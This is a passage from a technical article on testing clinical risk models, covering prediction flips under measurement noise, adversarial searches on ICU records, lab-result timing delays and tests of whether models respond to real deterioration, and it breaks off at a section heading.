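Here n is the number of patients, and the bracket counts 1 for a patient who flips and 0 for one who does not. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for testing decision-support models before deployment, average the flip rates over a set of perturbations and call the result the Perturbation Sensitivity Score, or PSS:

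PSS = (sum of the flip rates) / (number of perturbations)

A PSS of 0.05 means that, on average, a perturbation flips the prediction for one patient in twenty. The average can hide a high flip rate, since one perturbation that flips 20 percent of predictions and three that flip none also give 0.05. A test report should therefore list the flip rate for each perturbation next to the PSS.

Bellibatlu and colleagues add the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of patients by original score with their order by perturbed score. It equals 1 if the order stays the same. Like the AUROC, it can stay the same even when patients' classifications change, for example when every probe on a ward reads one point too low.

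Other published noise tests report summaries that can't be used to work out how many predictions would flip. The liver cancer score in *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* assigns points using fixed biomarker cut-offs. When the developers varied all the biomarker values by up to 5, 10 or 20 percent, the average AUROC was 0.89 each time. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but a patient whose biomarker is just below a cut-off could still gain a point. *Bayesian networks for predicting clinical outcomes in COVID-19 patients* describes a model that uses SpO2 to predict death, and reports a "mean variation" of 0.019 with 5 percent input noise and 0.067 with 15 percent. Whether a variation of 0.067 matters depends on how many patients are within that distance of the threshold.

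Even when the flip rate is low, a large share of the alerts can change. Suppose a model raises alerts for 40 of 1,000 patients, and measurement errors remove 10 of those alerts and create 10 new ones. The flip rate is only 2 percent, but a quarter of the original alerts have disappeared. The team should count lost and new alerts separately.

### What RISED found

Bellibatlu and colleagues first tried their method on a synthetic cohort of 10,000 patients. They trained XGBoost, a model built from many small decision trees, on 8,000 of them and tested it on the other 2,000. The AUROC was 0.961, which they attribute to the way they generated the data. They then perturbed the data in four ways: adding Gaussian noise at a level of 0.05 or 0.10, or multiplying every patient's age by 1.05 or 1.06.

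The PSS was 0.064, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.058 to 0.070. Under RISED's default rule, a model passes if the whole interval is below 0.05, so this one failed. The team describes that limit as a starting value that users should adjust. Flip rates ranged from 2.5 percent for one of the age changes to 10.1 percent for the stronger noise. All the rank correlations exceeded 0.95, so the order of patients hardly changed, and the team concluded that the flips were concentrated among patients near the threshold.

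In the same cohort, three models with nearly equal AUROCs differed in stability. A logistic model had an AUROC of 0.963 and a PSS of 0.027, and a random forest had an AUROC of 0.955 and a PSS of 0.019. XGBoost's predictions flipped for more than three times as many patients as the random forest's did.

The paper cautions that the PSS depends on the chosen perturbations and is not a fixed property of the model. The two noise perturbations alone would have given a PSS of roughly 0.09 to 0.10, while the two age changes alone would have given less than 0.05, a passing score. Multiplying age by 1.06 turns an 80-year-old into someone of almost 85, an error that few hospital records are likely to contain. The paper also calls Gaussian noise a baseline and recommends that hospitals build tests from changes that really happen in their records, such as a switch of lab units from mg/dL to mmol/L. The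 confidence interval reflects only which patients happened to be in the test set, so it does not account for the choice of perturbations.

RISED reports a remarkably low PSS of 0.0004 for a model that predicts readmission on Diabetes 130, a public dataset of real stays at 130 US hospitals. The model's AUROC was only 0.636, but on average, each perturbation flipped its predictions for about 8 of the 19,899 stays in the test set.

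A likely explanation is that hardly any patient had a score near the reference threshold of 0.50. A model that gave everyone a score of 0.10 would have a PSS of zero but would be useless. The other cohorts fit this explanation. Across the synthetic cohort and four sets of US health survey data in the table, the PSS rises with the share of people who have the outcome. When an outcome is rare, few scores are near 0.50.

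| Cohort | Test set | Share with the outcome | AUROC | PSS (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHIS 2024, heart disease | 1,950 | 7.5% | 0.836 | 0.011 (0.008–0.015) |
| NHIS 2023, diabetes | 5,423 | 11.2% | 0.839 | 0.017 (0.014–0.019) |
| NHANES 2021–2023, diabetes | 820 | 13.1% | 0.964 | 0.027 (0.020–0.033) |
| BRFSS 2024, heart disease | 8,978 | 21.1% | 0.767 | 0.036 (0.033–0.039) |
| Synthetic, adverse event | 2,000 | 30.0% | 0.961 | 0.064 (0.058–0.070) |

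Five cohorts with different features are too few to prove the point, but a hospital that raises alerts at a threshold of 0.25 should still test stability at that threshold. It should also repeat the test on its own records, because RISED's cohorts contain no hourly vital signs, and the synthetic cohort has no vital signs or lab results.

### Search for the smallest change that flips a patient

Some tests add random errors to a patient's record, like those that might occur in practice. Another kind searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* expresses this as finding the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x), where x is the patient's record and f(x) is the predicted class. Researchers call such a deliberately chosen change an adversarial attack, even if nobody intends harm.

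Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) gave an early example for hospital records in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to find the entries in a record that most need rechecking. Their model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.909, using 37,559 series of intensive care data from MIMIC-III, each with 6 vital signs and 13 lab values over 48 hours.

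For each correctly classified patient, the algorithm looked for an altered record that minimised this sum:

max(output for the current class − output for the other class, 0) + λ × (sum of all absolute changes)

The first term reaches zero when the other class's score equals that of the original class, which is the point where the prediction changes. The second term, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total size of the changes to the record. At each step the algorithm adjusts the record to make the other class more likely, then cancels any change smaller than λ, so most entries keep their original values. A larger λ produces fewer but bigger changes, so Sun's team tried several values for each patient and chose the best compromise between the size and the number of changes.

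Changing about 3 percent of the entries in a patient's record, each by less than 15 percent of the feature's range, could flip the prediction from survival to death for more than half of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. A full record has 19 × 48 = 912 entries, so 3 percent is about 27 entries. Flipping predictions from death to survival was harder.

The model predicts death even for some patients who are more likely to survive. Only 11.1 percent of the patients died, but the team trained the model on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which multiplies the predicted odds of death by about eight. If the model is otherwise well calibrated, its 0.5 threshold corresponds to a real risk of about 11 percent. Of the patients it predicted would die, 41 percent did.

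Sun and colleagues also ranked the features by susceptibility. For each feature at each hour, they multiplied the largest change the algorithm made in any patient by the share of patients in whom it changed that entry, then summed the products over the 48 hours.

| Feature | Survival to death: rank of 19 (score) | Death to survival: rank of 19 (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1 (0.64) | 2 (1.48) |
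| Creatinine | 5 (0.46) | 1 (1.95) |
| Heart rate | 7 (0.30) | 15 (0.13) |
| SpO2 | 13 (0.13) | 12 (0.28) |

The ranking of some features depends heavily on the direction of the flip. Lactate ranked 16th for flips towards death and 3rd for flips towards survival. The exact order deserves little weight, however, because the top scores differ by less than their stated spread. In the ranking for flips towards death, sodium, carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.57, each with a spread of 0.13. The formula also, oddly, gives a feature a higher score if the algorithm had to change it more, so one patient who needed an extreme change in sodium can raise sodium's overall score.

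### Is 0.15 of a range a small change?

Sun's paper gives no ranges in clinical units, but its preprocessing limits their width. The team replaced every value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third quartile. The remaining values can span at most four interquartile ranges, so 0.15 of the range is at most 0.6 of an interquartile range.

The table converts this into clinical units. The middle halves for sodium, creatinine and heart rate are assumptions about a typical intensive care unit, while the middle half for SpO2 comes from the arterial saturations in the English oximeter study. The creatinine range is cut off below zero and the SpO2 range above 100%.

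| Feature | Middle half of values | 0.15 of the widest range | Ordinary variation, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 136–141 mmol/L | 3 mmol/L | up to about 3 mmol/L between two blood draws |
| Creatinine | 60–130 µmol/L | 35 µmol/L | up to about 12 µmol/L between two draws, at a level of 90 |
| Heart rate | 75–95 per minute | 12 per minute | 2 or 4 per minute for one miscounted beat |
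| SpO2 | 94–97% | 1.6 points | scatter of about 3 points against arterial blood |

On these assumptions, the change is within ordinary variation for SpO2, at the outer limit for sodium, and nearly three times the outer limit for creatinine. A creatinine rise of 35 µmol/L within 48 hours would meet the usual international definition of acute kidney injury, which requires at least 26.5 µmol/L. A heart rate difference of 12 beats per minute is also too large to be a simple counting error. The claim that small changes flip the prediction for most patients therefore holds better for some features than for others.

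The actual changes may have been smaller or larger than this estimate. The figure of 0.15 is an upper limit for the largest change in a record, and the paper also mentions an average change below 0.02. If that average covers only the altered entries, most changes were tiny, about 0.4 mmol/L for sodium and 5 µmol/L for creatinine. But the team filled short records with a placeholder value before calculating the ranges. If the placeholder counted as a minimum or maximum, the true ranges were wider and the changes larger.

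The pattern of the changes is a bigger problem than their size. The algorithm can alter the sodium value at one hour without changing the hours around it. Laboratories measure sodium a few times a day at most, and Sun's team filled the empty hours with the average of the patient's own values, so an error in one result would also shift every filled hour. In one of the paper's examples, overestimating sodium in the hours before the prediction pushed the prediction towards survival, while overestimating it at the final hour pushed it towards death. A single wrong blood result is unlikely to produce this pattern.

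### Random errors and worst cases

Random errors mostly cancel out, whereas a worst-case search chooses changes that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a model gives 27 entries equal weight. If each entry changes by one unit in the direction that raises the score, the total change is 27. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the total change is typically about √27, or 5, and the chance that all 27 raise it is 1 in 134 million. Sun's result therefore establishes that a small change to most survivors' records can flip the prediction, but ordinary measurement error might almost never produce that change.

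A random test estimates how many alerts will change because of everyday errors, which a hospital needs to know to judge the effect on its staff and patients. A worst-case test is useful when the hospital wants a guarantee that an alert won't change, or when someone might tamper with a record. For a logistic model, simple arithmetic gives the guarantee. If the errors stay within 2 points of SpO2, 4 beats per minute and 0.2 mmol/L of lactate, the invented model's log-odds can change by at most 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.62. If a patient's margin is larger than that, the alert can't flip, however the errors combine. With a margin of 0.50, the alert could flip in the worst case, although the chance under random errors is only about 1 percent.

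No such sum is available for a neural network like Sun's. The algorithm can find a flip, but a flip may still exist even when the algorithm finds none.

Balendran and colleagues found that 90 percent of the adversarial (worst-case) tests in their review concerned deep learning models trained on images, and only one study attacked clinical notes. Later work on patient records has tried to make the changes more realistic. *SurvAttack* (2024) presents an attack on models that predict the time until an event, and aims to keep the altered record clinically consistent with the original. The attack needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital could in principle run a similar one on a vendor's model.

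Recent tests still have problems with units. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for testing seizure detectors that read brain waves, lists as a limitation that its adversarial changes are in normalised units instead of microvolts. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) tests models that recommend sepsis treatment by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to creatinine alone. If the unit is mg/dL, that is 44 µmol/L, far more than two blood draws would normally differ. The paper then rescales the results so that the least sensitive model scores 100 percent. A model could therefore get that score even if its recommendations changed a great deal, as long as those of the other models changed more.

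### Report the results by margin and subgroup

A flip rate for a whole hospital combines patients who are very unlikely to flip with patients who flip at the slightest error, so it depends on how many patients are near the threshold. *A Risk Assessment of the Jaffe vs Enzymatic Method for Creatinine Measurement* illustrates this with two hypothetical populations and the estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function. The same measurement error misclassifies the most people at the cut-off of 60 in a fairly healthy population, but at 30 in a population with kidney disease.

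Hospitals can make their results easier to compare by grouping patients by margin, such as 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and above 0.5 in log-odds, and reporting the flip rate and number of patients for each group. If two hospitals use the same model and have similar measurement errors, their flip rates for the same group should be close even if their overall rates differ.

Subgroups need separate results because measurement errors differ between groups. For example, pulse oximeter error varies with skin tone. Estimates from small groups are imprecise. If predictions flip for 5 of 100 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 2 to 11 percent. The report should include that interval, because 5 percent alone would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

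Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that about 1,500 patients are enough to distinguish a PSS of 4 or 6 percent from the 5 percent limit. Judging by the width of their intervals, that is about right for an average over four perturbations. The usual calculation gives about 3,000 patients for the flip rate of a single perturbation.

The confidence intervals should come from resampling whole patients. A model that scores a patient every hour for five days produces 120 rows that are far from independent. Treating them as 120 separate patients would make the interval much too narrow. RISED acknowledges a milder version of this problem in its interval for Diabetes 130, which came from resampling hospital stays even though some patients had more than one.

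## What happens when a lab result arrives earlier or later?

A prediction can also depend on when a correct result reaches the record, even if the patient's condition is the same. Suppose a new blood sample shows that the invented patient's lactate has risen from 2.1 to 3.0 mmol/L. The model scores the patient every hour on the hour. If the result reaches the record at 13:55, the 14:00 run uses 3.0, the log-odds rise from −1.18 to −0.73, and the risk score is 0.325, above the alert threshold of 0.25. If the result arrives at 14:05, the 14:00 run still uses 2.1, the risk score is 0.235, and there is no alert until 15:00.

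### Which time stamps matter?

A single lab result can have several time stamps. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists five: when a clinician orders the test, when the sample is due, when a nurse takes it, when a preliminary result becomes available, and when the laboratory releases the final one. The value describes the patient when the sample was taken, but a live model can't use it until it appears in the record.

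Developers who train or test a model on old records have to choose among these times. Albu and colleagues recommend the posting time for the model's inputs. If the nurse took the invented patient's sample at 13:10 and the lactate of 3.0 posted at 14:05, developers who file the result under 13:10 will give the 14:00 run in their test a value that was not yet available. This error is called a temporal leak, and it makes the model look faster than it can be in use. For outcomes such as the onset of kidney injury, Albu and colleagues recommend the collection time, because the creatinine had already risen when the nurse took the blood.

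Vital signs have a similar problem when nurses chart them late. In one of Albu's examples, a nurse completes a task at the bedside at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, and the software fills in the scheduled time of 8:00. A test on old records could then give the model's 9:00 run an observation that the nurse had not yet made, while in live use the model would not receive it until 11:31. Many time stamps on the exact hour are a warning sign of this problem. Some databases also keep only the time of the last modification, so a result that posted at 13:55 and received its final validation at 16:00 may appear to have arrived about two hours late.

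Staff sometimes learn a result before it reaches the model. *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* excludes bedside tests such as lactate from its analysis because the nurse who runs the test tells the doctor the result directly, before anyone enters it in the record. An alert based on that lactate may therefore give the doctor no new information.

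### How a time shift changes the input

In the lactate example, the pipeline carries the old value forward until the new result posts, so the size of the error depends on how much the patient's lactate has changed since the last test. If the new result had also been 2.1, the delay would not have affected this model's prediction.

A shift in timing can also move a result into a different hourly interval. Suppose a lactate of 3.0 posts at 13:40, a repeat test gives 2.2, and the pipeline takes the median of each hour's results. If the repeat posts at 13:58, the 14:00 run uses 2.6 and gives a risk score of 0.283. With no further result, the 15:00 run gives the same score, and the patient still counts as high risk. If the repeat posts four minutes later, at 14:02, the 14:00 score is 0.325 and the 15:00 score is 0.244, which is below the high-risk threshold.

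Some models also use the time since the last measurement. COMPOSER, the sepsis model from San Diego, gives older values less weight, so the weight depends on whether a hospital counts a result's age from sample collection or from posting. With the model's starting setting of α = 1, a newly posted result from a three-hour-old sample has a weight of 0.94 if its age is counted from collection and 1 if it is counted from posting. That difference is small, but if training raises α to 2, the weight counted from collection falls to 0.76. Hospitals that count age differently would then give the same model noticeably different inputs for the same blood sample.

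Other models include a missingness indicator, a yes-or-no feature for whether a measurement exists. Suppose the invented model also added 0.40 to the log-odds whenever a lactate result had posted in the past eight hours. If the invented patient's earlier result were older than that, a new lactate of 2.1, the same value as before, would raise the risk score from 0.235 to 0.314 and trigger an alert. Eight hours later, the indicator would switch off and the score would drop without any new information about the patient.

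### How the scoring schedule turns minutes into hours

A short delay in a lab result matters only if the model runs after the result would have posted but before it does. If results post at times unrelated to the model's schedule, the chance of this is the delay divided by the time between runs. When it happens, the result reaches the model one run later.

| Time between runs | Chance that a 10-minute delay misses a run | Delay if it does |
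|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 17% | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 2.8% | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.7% | 24 hours |

The average delay is 10 minutes in every row, but the less often a model runs, the more of that average comes from rare long delays. The first two rows match the second Epic model and COMPOSER. The third resembles a postoperative mortality model at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, the age of that model's data depended mainly on a program that extracted clinical data every six hours. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes a hospital mortality model that runs at 5 am on data updated at midnight, so patients wait 5 to 29 hours after admission for a score.

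The assumption about posting times can fail. If a ward takes most of its blood samples at 6:00 and the results usually post just before 8:00, a laboratory delay could make many of them miss the 8:00 run together.

### Replay the record with shifted results

A hospital team can test a model's sensitivity to timing by replaying old records. For each scoring time, the software rebuilds the input using only the data that had posted by then, and the frozen model scores it. The team then shifts the posting times, replays the records again and compares the two series of scores.

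Before shifting a lab result's arrival time, the team should check the replay. Albu and colleagues recommend processing each complete admission once, then again step by step, using only the data up to each scoring time. If the two sets of inputs differ, the pipeline is using information from the future. The team should also compare the replayed scores with the stored ones, as usual.

The simplest replay shifts every lab result later, then earlier, by a fixed 15, 30, 60 or 120 minutes, but never to before the laboratory could have finished the test. A more realistic replay uses turnaround times, the intervals between order or collection and result. *Data quality assessment in emergency medical services* measured 215 of these in emergency departments. On average, results became available 118 minutes after staff entered the order in the hospital system, with a standard deviation of 66 minutes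 and a maximum of 497.

These figures include the wait for the blood draw and combine different tests, so a hospital should use its own records for each test. It should sample from the actual times rather than from a bell curve, because a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would put about 4 percent of results before their orders. One of the 215 real intervals was also negative, by 68 minutes, probably because of a wrong time stamp or an order entered afterwards. The hospital should remove such cases before sampling.

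If the team replaces each real turnaround time with an independent draw from the same distribution, the shifts average zero but have a standard deviation of √2 × 66, or 93 minutes. Results from the same tube, such as sodium and creatinine, should usually shift together. The team also has to decide how to handle results that post out of order. Suppose a lactate of 3.0 posts after a newer sample's 2.0. A pipeline that uses the most recently posted value will replace the 2.0 with the older 3.0 and raise a false alarm. If the pipeline sorts by collection time instead, it will never use the 3.0 as the current value, so the patient may get no alert.

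At each step, the team records flips, as in the tests of altered values, and the time of each patient's first alert. A flip rate per hour can make the effect look trivial. If a delay postpones an alert by one hour in a five-day stay, only one of 120 hourly classifications changes, or 0.8 percent, but that hour may matter a great deal for a patient with sepsis. The team should therefore report the share of alerts that keep their time, the median and longest shifts among the rest, and the numbers of lost and new alerts. The replay should also include the rules for repeat alerts. COMPOSER, for example, has a silent period of 8 or 12 hours after a nurse responds, so a later first alert can also postpone the next one.

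Replay is limited because it changes when a result arrives but leaves the rest of the record as it was, whatever the delay. If a doctor gave fluids at 14:10 after seeing the lactate, the later blood pressures reflect that treatment. If the lactate had arrived two hours late, the doctor might have treated the patient later, and the blood pressures would have been different. Short delays are therefore easier to interpret than long ones.

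### What published tests of delay found

*Event Prediction Model Considering Time and Input Error Using Electronic Medical Records* (Sung, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of delayed input, done in South Korea. The team developed models to predict death, sepsis and acute kidney injury with data from 21,732 intensive care patients and validated them on 2,487 from a second hospital. The models are LSTMs, the type of neural network that Sun and colleagues tested, and use 6 vital signs, 11 lab tests, age and a consciousness score. For each outcome, the team trained separate models for three time windows, such as death within 3, 6 or 12 hours.

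Sung and colleagues simulated delay by deleting up to 10 hours of data for two randomly chosen vital signs and filling the gap with the last earlier value. The average AUROC in the validation cohort barely changed, and the logistic regression and XGBoost comparison models were just as stable. Sung and colleagues suggest that carrying values forward kept the delayed data close to the original.

The result was different when they tested wrong values by adding Gaussian noise to two vital signs, at levels from 0.001 to 1 times each feature's scale. At the highest level, the AUROC for predicting death fell by 0.0004 for the LSTM, 0.073 for XGBoost and 0.270 for logistic regression. The paper prints "dropped to" 0.0004, but this must mean "dropped by", since an AUROC that low would mean the model rated nearly every survivor as more likely to die than nearly every patient who died.

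The comparison may make the LSTM look more robust to noise than it is. The noise affected only about 10 percent of the hours in its sequence, so most of its values for those vital signs were still correct. The other two models use one summary value per vital sign, so when noise changes that value, they have no correct value for that vital sign.

The delay result is reassuring about vital signs in these models, but it doesn't show what happens when lab results are late. Intensive care staff record vital signs often, and the team delayed only two of the six vital signs and none of the lab tests. A stable AUROC also doesn't show that individual alerts were stable, because one lost alert barely changes an average over so many pairs of patients. Sung's team concluded that doctors could trust the model more because it is robust to delay, but supporting that conclusion would require a count of changed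 alerts.

Real data feeds are a harder test than simulated gaps. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studied a University of Michigan model that estimates each patient's daily risk of a hospital-acquired bowel infection, *Clostridioides difficile*. For a year, the researchers ran the model on a live feed with delays of up to eight hours. They then reran it on the same 26,864 hospital stays using data from a research database, which receives data a day to a week late but in a more complete form.

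The AUROC was 0.767 with the live data and 0.783 with the later extraction, a difference that was not statistically significant. The highest scores from each stay had a correlation of 0.9 between the two sources, but in 46 stays they differed by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. In 41 of those 46, the live pipeline had failed to run on many days, so failed runs explain most of these large differences and slightly late results probably explain few.

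But smaller differences were common. Of the model's 8,070 yes-or-no features, 77 percent differed between the two sources on at least one patient-day, and 20 percent differed on more than 1 percent of patient-days. Some of these differences come from how each system processes the data, not from timing. Ötles and colleagues did not report how many patients crossed the decision threshold, but their comparison shows that AUROCs can be similar even when some patients' scores are very different.

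Waiting for more data can also make a model more accurate but less useful. *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)* uses the score closest to four hours after a patient's arrival, when many lab results were still pending. It describes the loss in AUC, compared with using the best data available afterwards, as trivial for predicting readmission and acceptable for predicting death in hospital. The change in AUC does not show how many patients' classifications changed as the remaining results came in.

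Two tests from 2026 examine timing more directly, though neither measures changes in a risk score. *CLIR-Bench* (2026) tests AI models with questions about irregular clinical time series. Randomly shifting the time stamps lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6, a family of language models, by 2.0 percentage points, while removing them lowered it by 3.2 points and shuffling the order of the observations lowered it by 5.5. Accuracy evidently depended more on the order of events than on their exact times. However, these results don't show whether a clinical alert would be missed, and accuracy rose on some tasks after the data were altered.

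*INTERVenE* (2026) describes a model that first converts measurements into periods with a state, such as high, or a trend, such as rising. Its developers removed 10 percent of the observations at random from 500 admissions. The states then agreed with the originals for 93.9 percent of the time covered, and the trends for 85.6 percent. A trend needs at least two readings, so losing one can affect it more than a state. This suggests that models with features such as "lactate rising" need especially careful testing with delayed results, though the developers compared only the inputs and did not rerun the predictions.

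### When the timing is itself a predictor

The time at which a clinician orders a test can be informative, because clinicians order more tests, and at more unusual hours, when they are worried about a patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 lab tests, it compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. The timing variables were the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind.

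For 174 lab tests, the result, the timing or both helped predict three-year survival better than age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests, or 68 percent. For example, 85.4 percent of patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am were alive three years later, compared with 91.4 percent of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless the patient is seriously ill. The interval between two tests was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests that could be studied in pairs, while the result was best for 56.

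The finding does not apply equally to every test or setting. For lactate, the result predicted survival better than the timing did. The cohort also included outpatients, so the effect of the hour partly reflects the difference between hospital and clinic patients, although Agniel and colleagues found that setting did not explain all of it. The study also looked at three-year survival, while a sepsis alert covers a much shorter period.

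A test of delayed results should shift the times when results are posted to the record but leave the times when tests were ordered unchanged. A doctor who repeats a test after two hours may be worried about the patient, while a two-hour queue in the laboratory gives no information about the patient. A model that measures the interval between posting times can't distinguish the two, so a laboratory delay distorts what may be one of its strongest predictors. Changes in ordering habits should be tested separately.

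Ordering habits also differ between hospitals, which can make a model hard to transfer. Researchers studied patients from an intensive care unit in Boston and from an intensive care unit and general wards in Memphis. They built logistic models to predict, 1 to 12 hours ahead, when a patient would start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Some models used only age, vital signs and lab values, some used only indicators of whether staff had measured each variable recently, and some used both.

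The models with both kinds of feature performed best on patients from the group they were trained on. When the researchers tested the Boston models on Memphis patients, adding the indicators improved the AUROC in only 2 of 24 comparisons, and the models with indicators alone often did no better than chance. Adding the indicators helped in 21 of 24 comparisons when the researchers moved models between the Memphis intensive care unit and the Memphis wards, probably because staff in the same hospital system share habits.

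For example, about 66 percent of the Boston intensive care patients had a lactate test in their first 24 hours, compared with 11 percent of those in Memphis. Because a recent lactate test was routine in Boston but a sign of unusual concern in Memphis, a coefficient learned in Boston would mean something different in Memphis.

One remedy was to include the indicators during training and ignore them when making predictions. This usually improved the Boston models' performance in Memphis, possibly because the indicators had accounted for local habits that would otherwise have distorted the coefficients of the vital signs and lab values. The benefit was less clear for the Memphis models. With this approach, a result's arrival can't change the prediction through a missingness indicator, though a late result can still affect it through carry-forward.

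*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) takes the opposite approach and models the measurement process. Its neural network, DeepJoint, learns the time between lab orders and which of 21 tests staff performed, alongside the patient's outcome. This made its predictions more robust to the change between weekday and weekend admissions, while models that ignored the measurement process lost performance. The two results need not conflict, since weekends probably change ordering habits less than a move from Boston to Memphis does. A hospital that adopts either kind of model would still need to test it with the hospital's own lab delays, because neither experiment examined late results.

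## When should a change in the input move the prediction?

The tests so far check whether a model's output stays the same when a reading is slightly wrong or a result arrives late. But the output should sometimes change. If the invented patient's SpO2 fell from 92 to 85 percent, the risk score should rise, and a model whose score stayed at 0.235 would be dangerous despite its stability.

If stability is the only test, models that respond weakly to their inputs score better. Suppose developers cut the SpO2 coefficient of the invented model from 0.20 to 0.05. A one-point error in SpO2 then moves the log-odds only a quarter as much. But the altered model is also slower to raise an alert for the reference patient, who has an SpO2 of 96 percent and a risk of 0.047. If only this patient's SpO2 falls, the original model raises an alert at 86 percent, while the altered model doesn't raise one until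 57 percent.

Lipschitzness, a common measure of robustness, limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. A low limit protects the score from measurement error, but it may also keep the score from rising when a patient gets worse. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) share this concern in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*.

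A stability test therefore needs a matching test of response, and both can use the same measure. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, define responsiveness as the probability that a model gives a chosen output when its input changes in a specified way:

responsiveness = share of altered records for which the model gives the chosen output

A tester can measure a model's responsiveness by randomly altering copies of a patient's record and estimating the share that would produce a chosen output, such as an alert for a patient who doesn't have one. Responsiveness should be low if the alterations imitate measurement error and high if they imitate serious deterioration. The method needs only the model's outputs. If none of 299 randomly altered copies triggers an alert, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all such copies would.

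### Where measurement error ends

For creatinine, error is fairly easy to tell from deterioration, because at a level of 90 µmol/L ordinary variation accounts for changes of up to about 12 µmol/L, well below the rise of 26.5 that defines acute kidney injury. A rise of 18 is probably real but doesn't meet the definition. A tester could check that the score changes little when creatinine rises by less than 12, clearly increases when it rises by more than 26.5, and doesn't fall in between.

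Whether a drop in SpO2 should move the prediction depends on how staff took the readings. If two oximeters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the second will read at least 5 points lower than the first about 12 percent of the time when the patient's saturation hasn't changed. If repeat readings from one probe have a standard deviation of 1 point, a fall that large happens by chance in only about 2 of 10,000 pairs. Several low readings in a row are stronger evidence of a real fall than a single one, which might come from a loose probe. A test of the model's response should therefore change a vital sign over several hours.

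### Test cases built from healthy patients

Pias's team tested models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. They trained the models on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and, separately, on 30,681 stays from eICU, a database from many US hospitals. The patient died in 13.2 percent of the MIMIC-III stays and 11.5 percent of the eICU stays. The models included a logistic regression, three kinds of tree model, an LSTM, a transformer and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each variable separately before combining them.

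An ordinary test set contains few patients with extreme readings, so the team created 177,495 test cases from five real patients who had survived and had healthy readings. For each patient, they replaced one vital sign with values around a chosen level for all 48 hours, and repeated this for every level found in the data. They also changed two or six vital signs together, and varied scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, speech and movement responses.

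Another 12 cases came from gradient ascent, starting from three other healthy survivors. The gradient shows which small changes to the record would most increase the LSTM's prediction error. The algorithm makes those changes and repeats the calculation:

new record = old record + step size × gradient of the error

The starting patients survived, so increasing the error means increasing the predicted risk of death. In nine of the 12 resulting records one vital sign gets steadily worse, and in the other three records three vital signs do. Two doctors reviewed the records and confirmed that all 12 patients should count as high risk, so a flip is the correct response here. Sun's team used a similar search in the adversarial test described earlier but counted a flip as a failure.

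The LSTM raised an alert for 8 of the 12, and the channel-wise LSTM and the logistic regression for 4 each. This comparison favours the LSTM because the search followed the LSTM's gradient. Even so, the LSTM's average scores for the cases it detected were only 0.22 or 0.23, against a threshold of 0.22.

### Results for individual vital signs

The next table shows how three of the models trained on MIMIC-III responded when one vital sign moved into a critical range and everything else stayed healthy.

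| Vital sign | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | rises when high, not when low | slight rise when high, to about 0.05 | rises when high, not when low |
| Temperature | rises when low, not when high | at most 0.08 when below 34 °C | responds at one end only |
| Glucose | almost flat | almost flat | rises when high |
| Diastolic pressure | very low throughout | small response at one end | rises when low |
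| Systolic pressure | rises at both ends | small response at one end | responds at one end only |
| SpO2 | no adequate rise when low | almost flat | clear rise when low |

The transformer, a more advanced model, did somewhat better. It also responded to high systolic pressure and, weakly, to low systolic pressure, but it missed very slow breathing and high temperatures. Among the tree models, the random forest responded well to most vital signs, while XGBoost and AdaBoost hardly responded. Giving deaths more weight in training or adding synthetic deaths to the training data helped little.

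When one vital sign was critical, the logistic regression classified an average of 37.7 percent of the cases correctly, the LSTM 37.8 percent and the channel-wise LSTM 22.4 percent. When several were critical, the averages were 6.2, 45.7 and 69.3 percent. According to the abstract, the mortality models missed 66 percent of the injuries, but the main text doesn't show the calculation. The mean of the six averages above gives about 64 percent missed.

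Some of these misses may not be real, depending on how the right answer is defined. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. For the rest, the team labelled a patient as a death if a vital sign stayed in a critical range, based on normal values for healthy people. But many intensive care patients have abnormal readings, and almost nine in ten patients in these databases survived. A score of 0.15 might be reasonable for a patient with persistently high glucose, yet the test would count it as a miss.

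Some of the results don't depend on the labels. When all six vital signs were critically high, the logistic regression gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy patient the case was derived from. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with normal eye and speech scores and no movement response, but 0.58 to the same patient with some movement, even though some movement is an improvement.

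### How realistic is a change in one vital sign?

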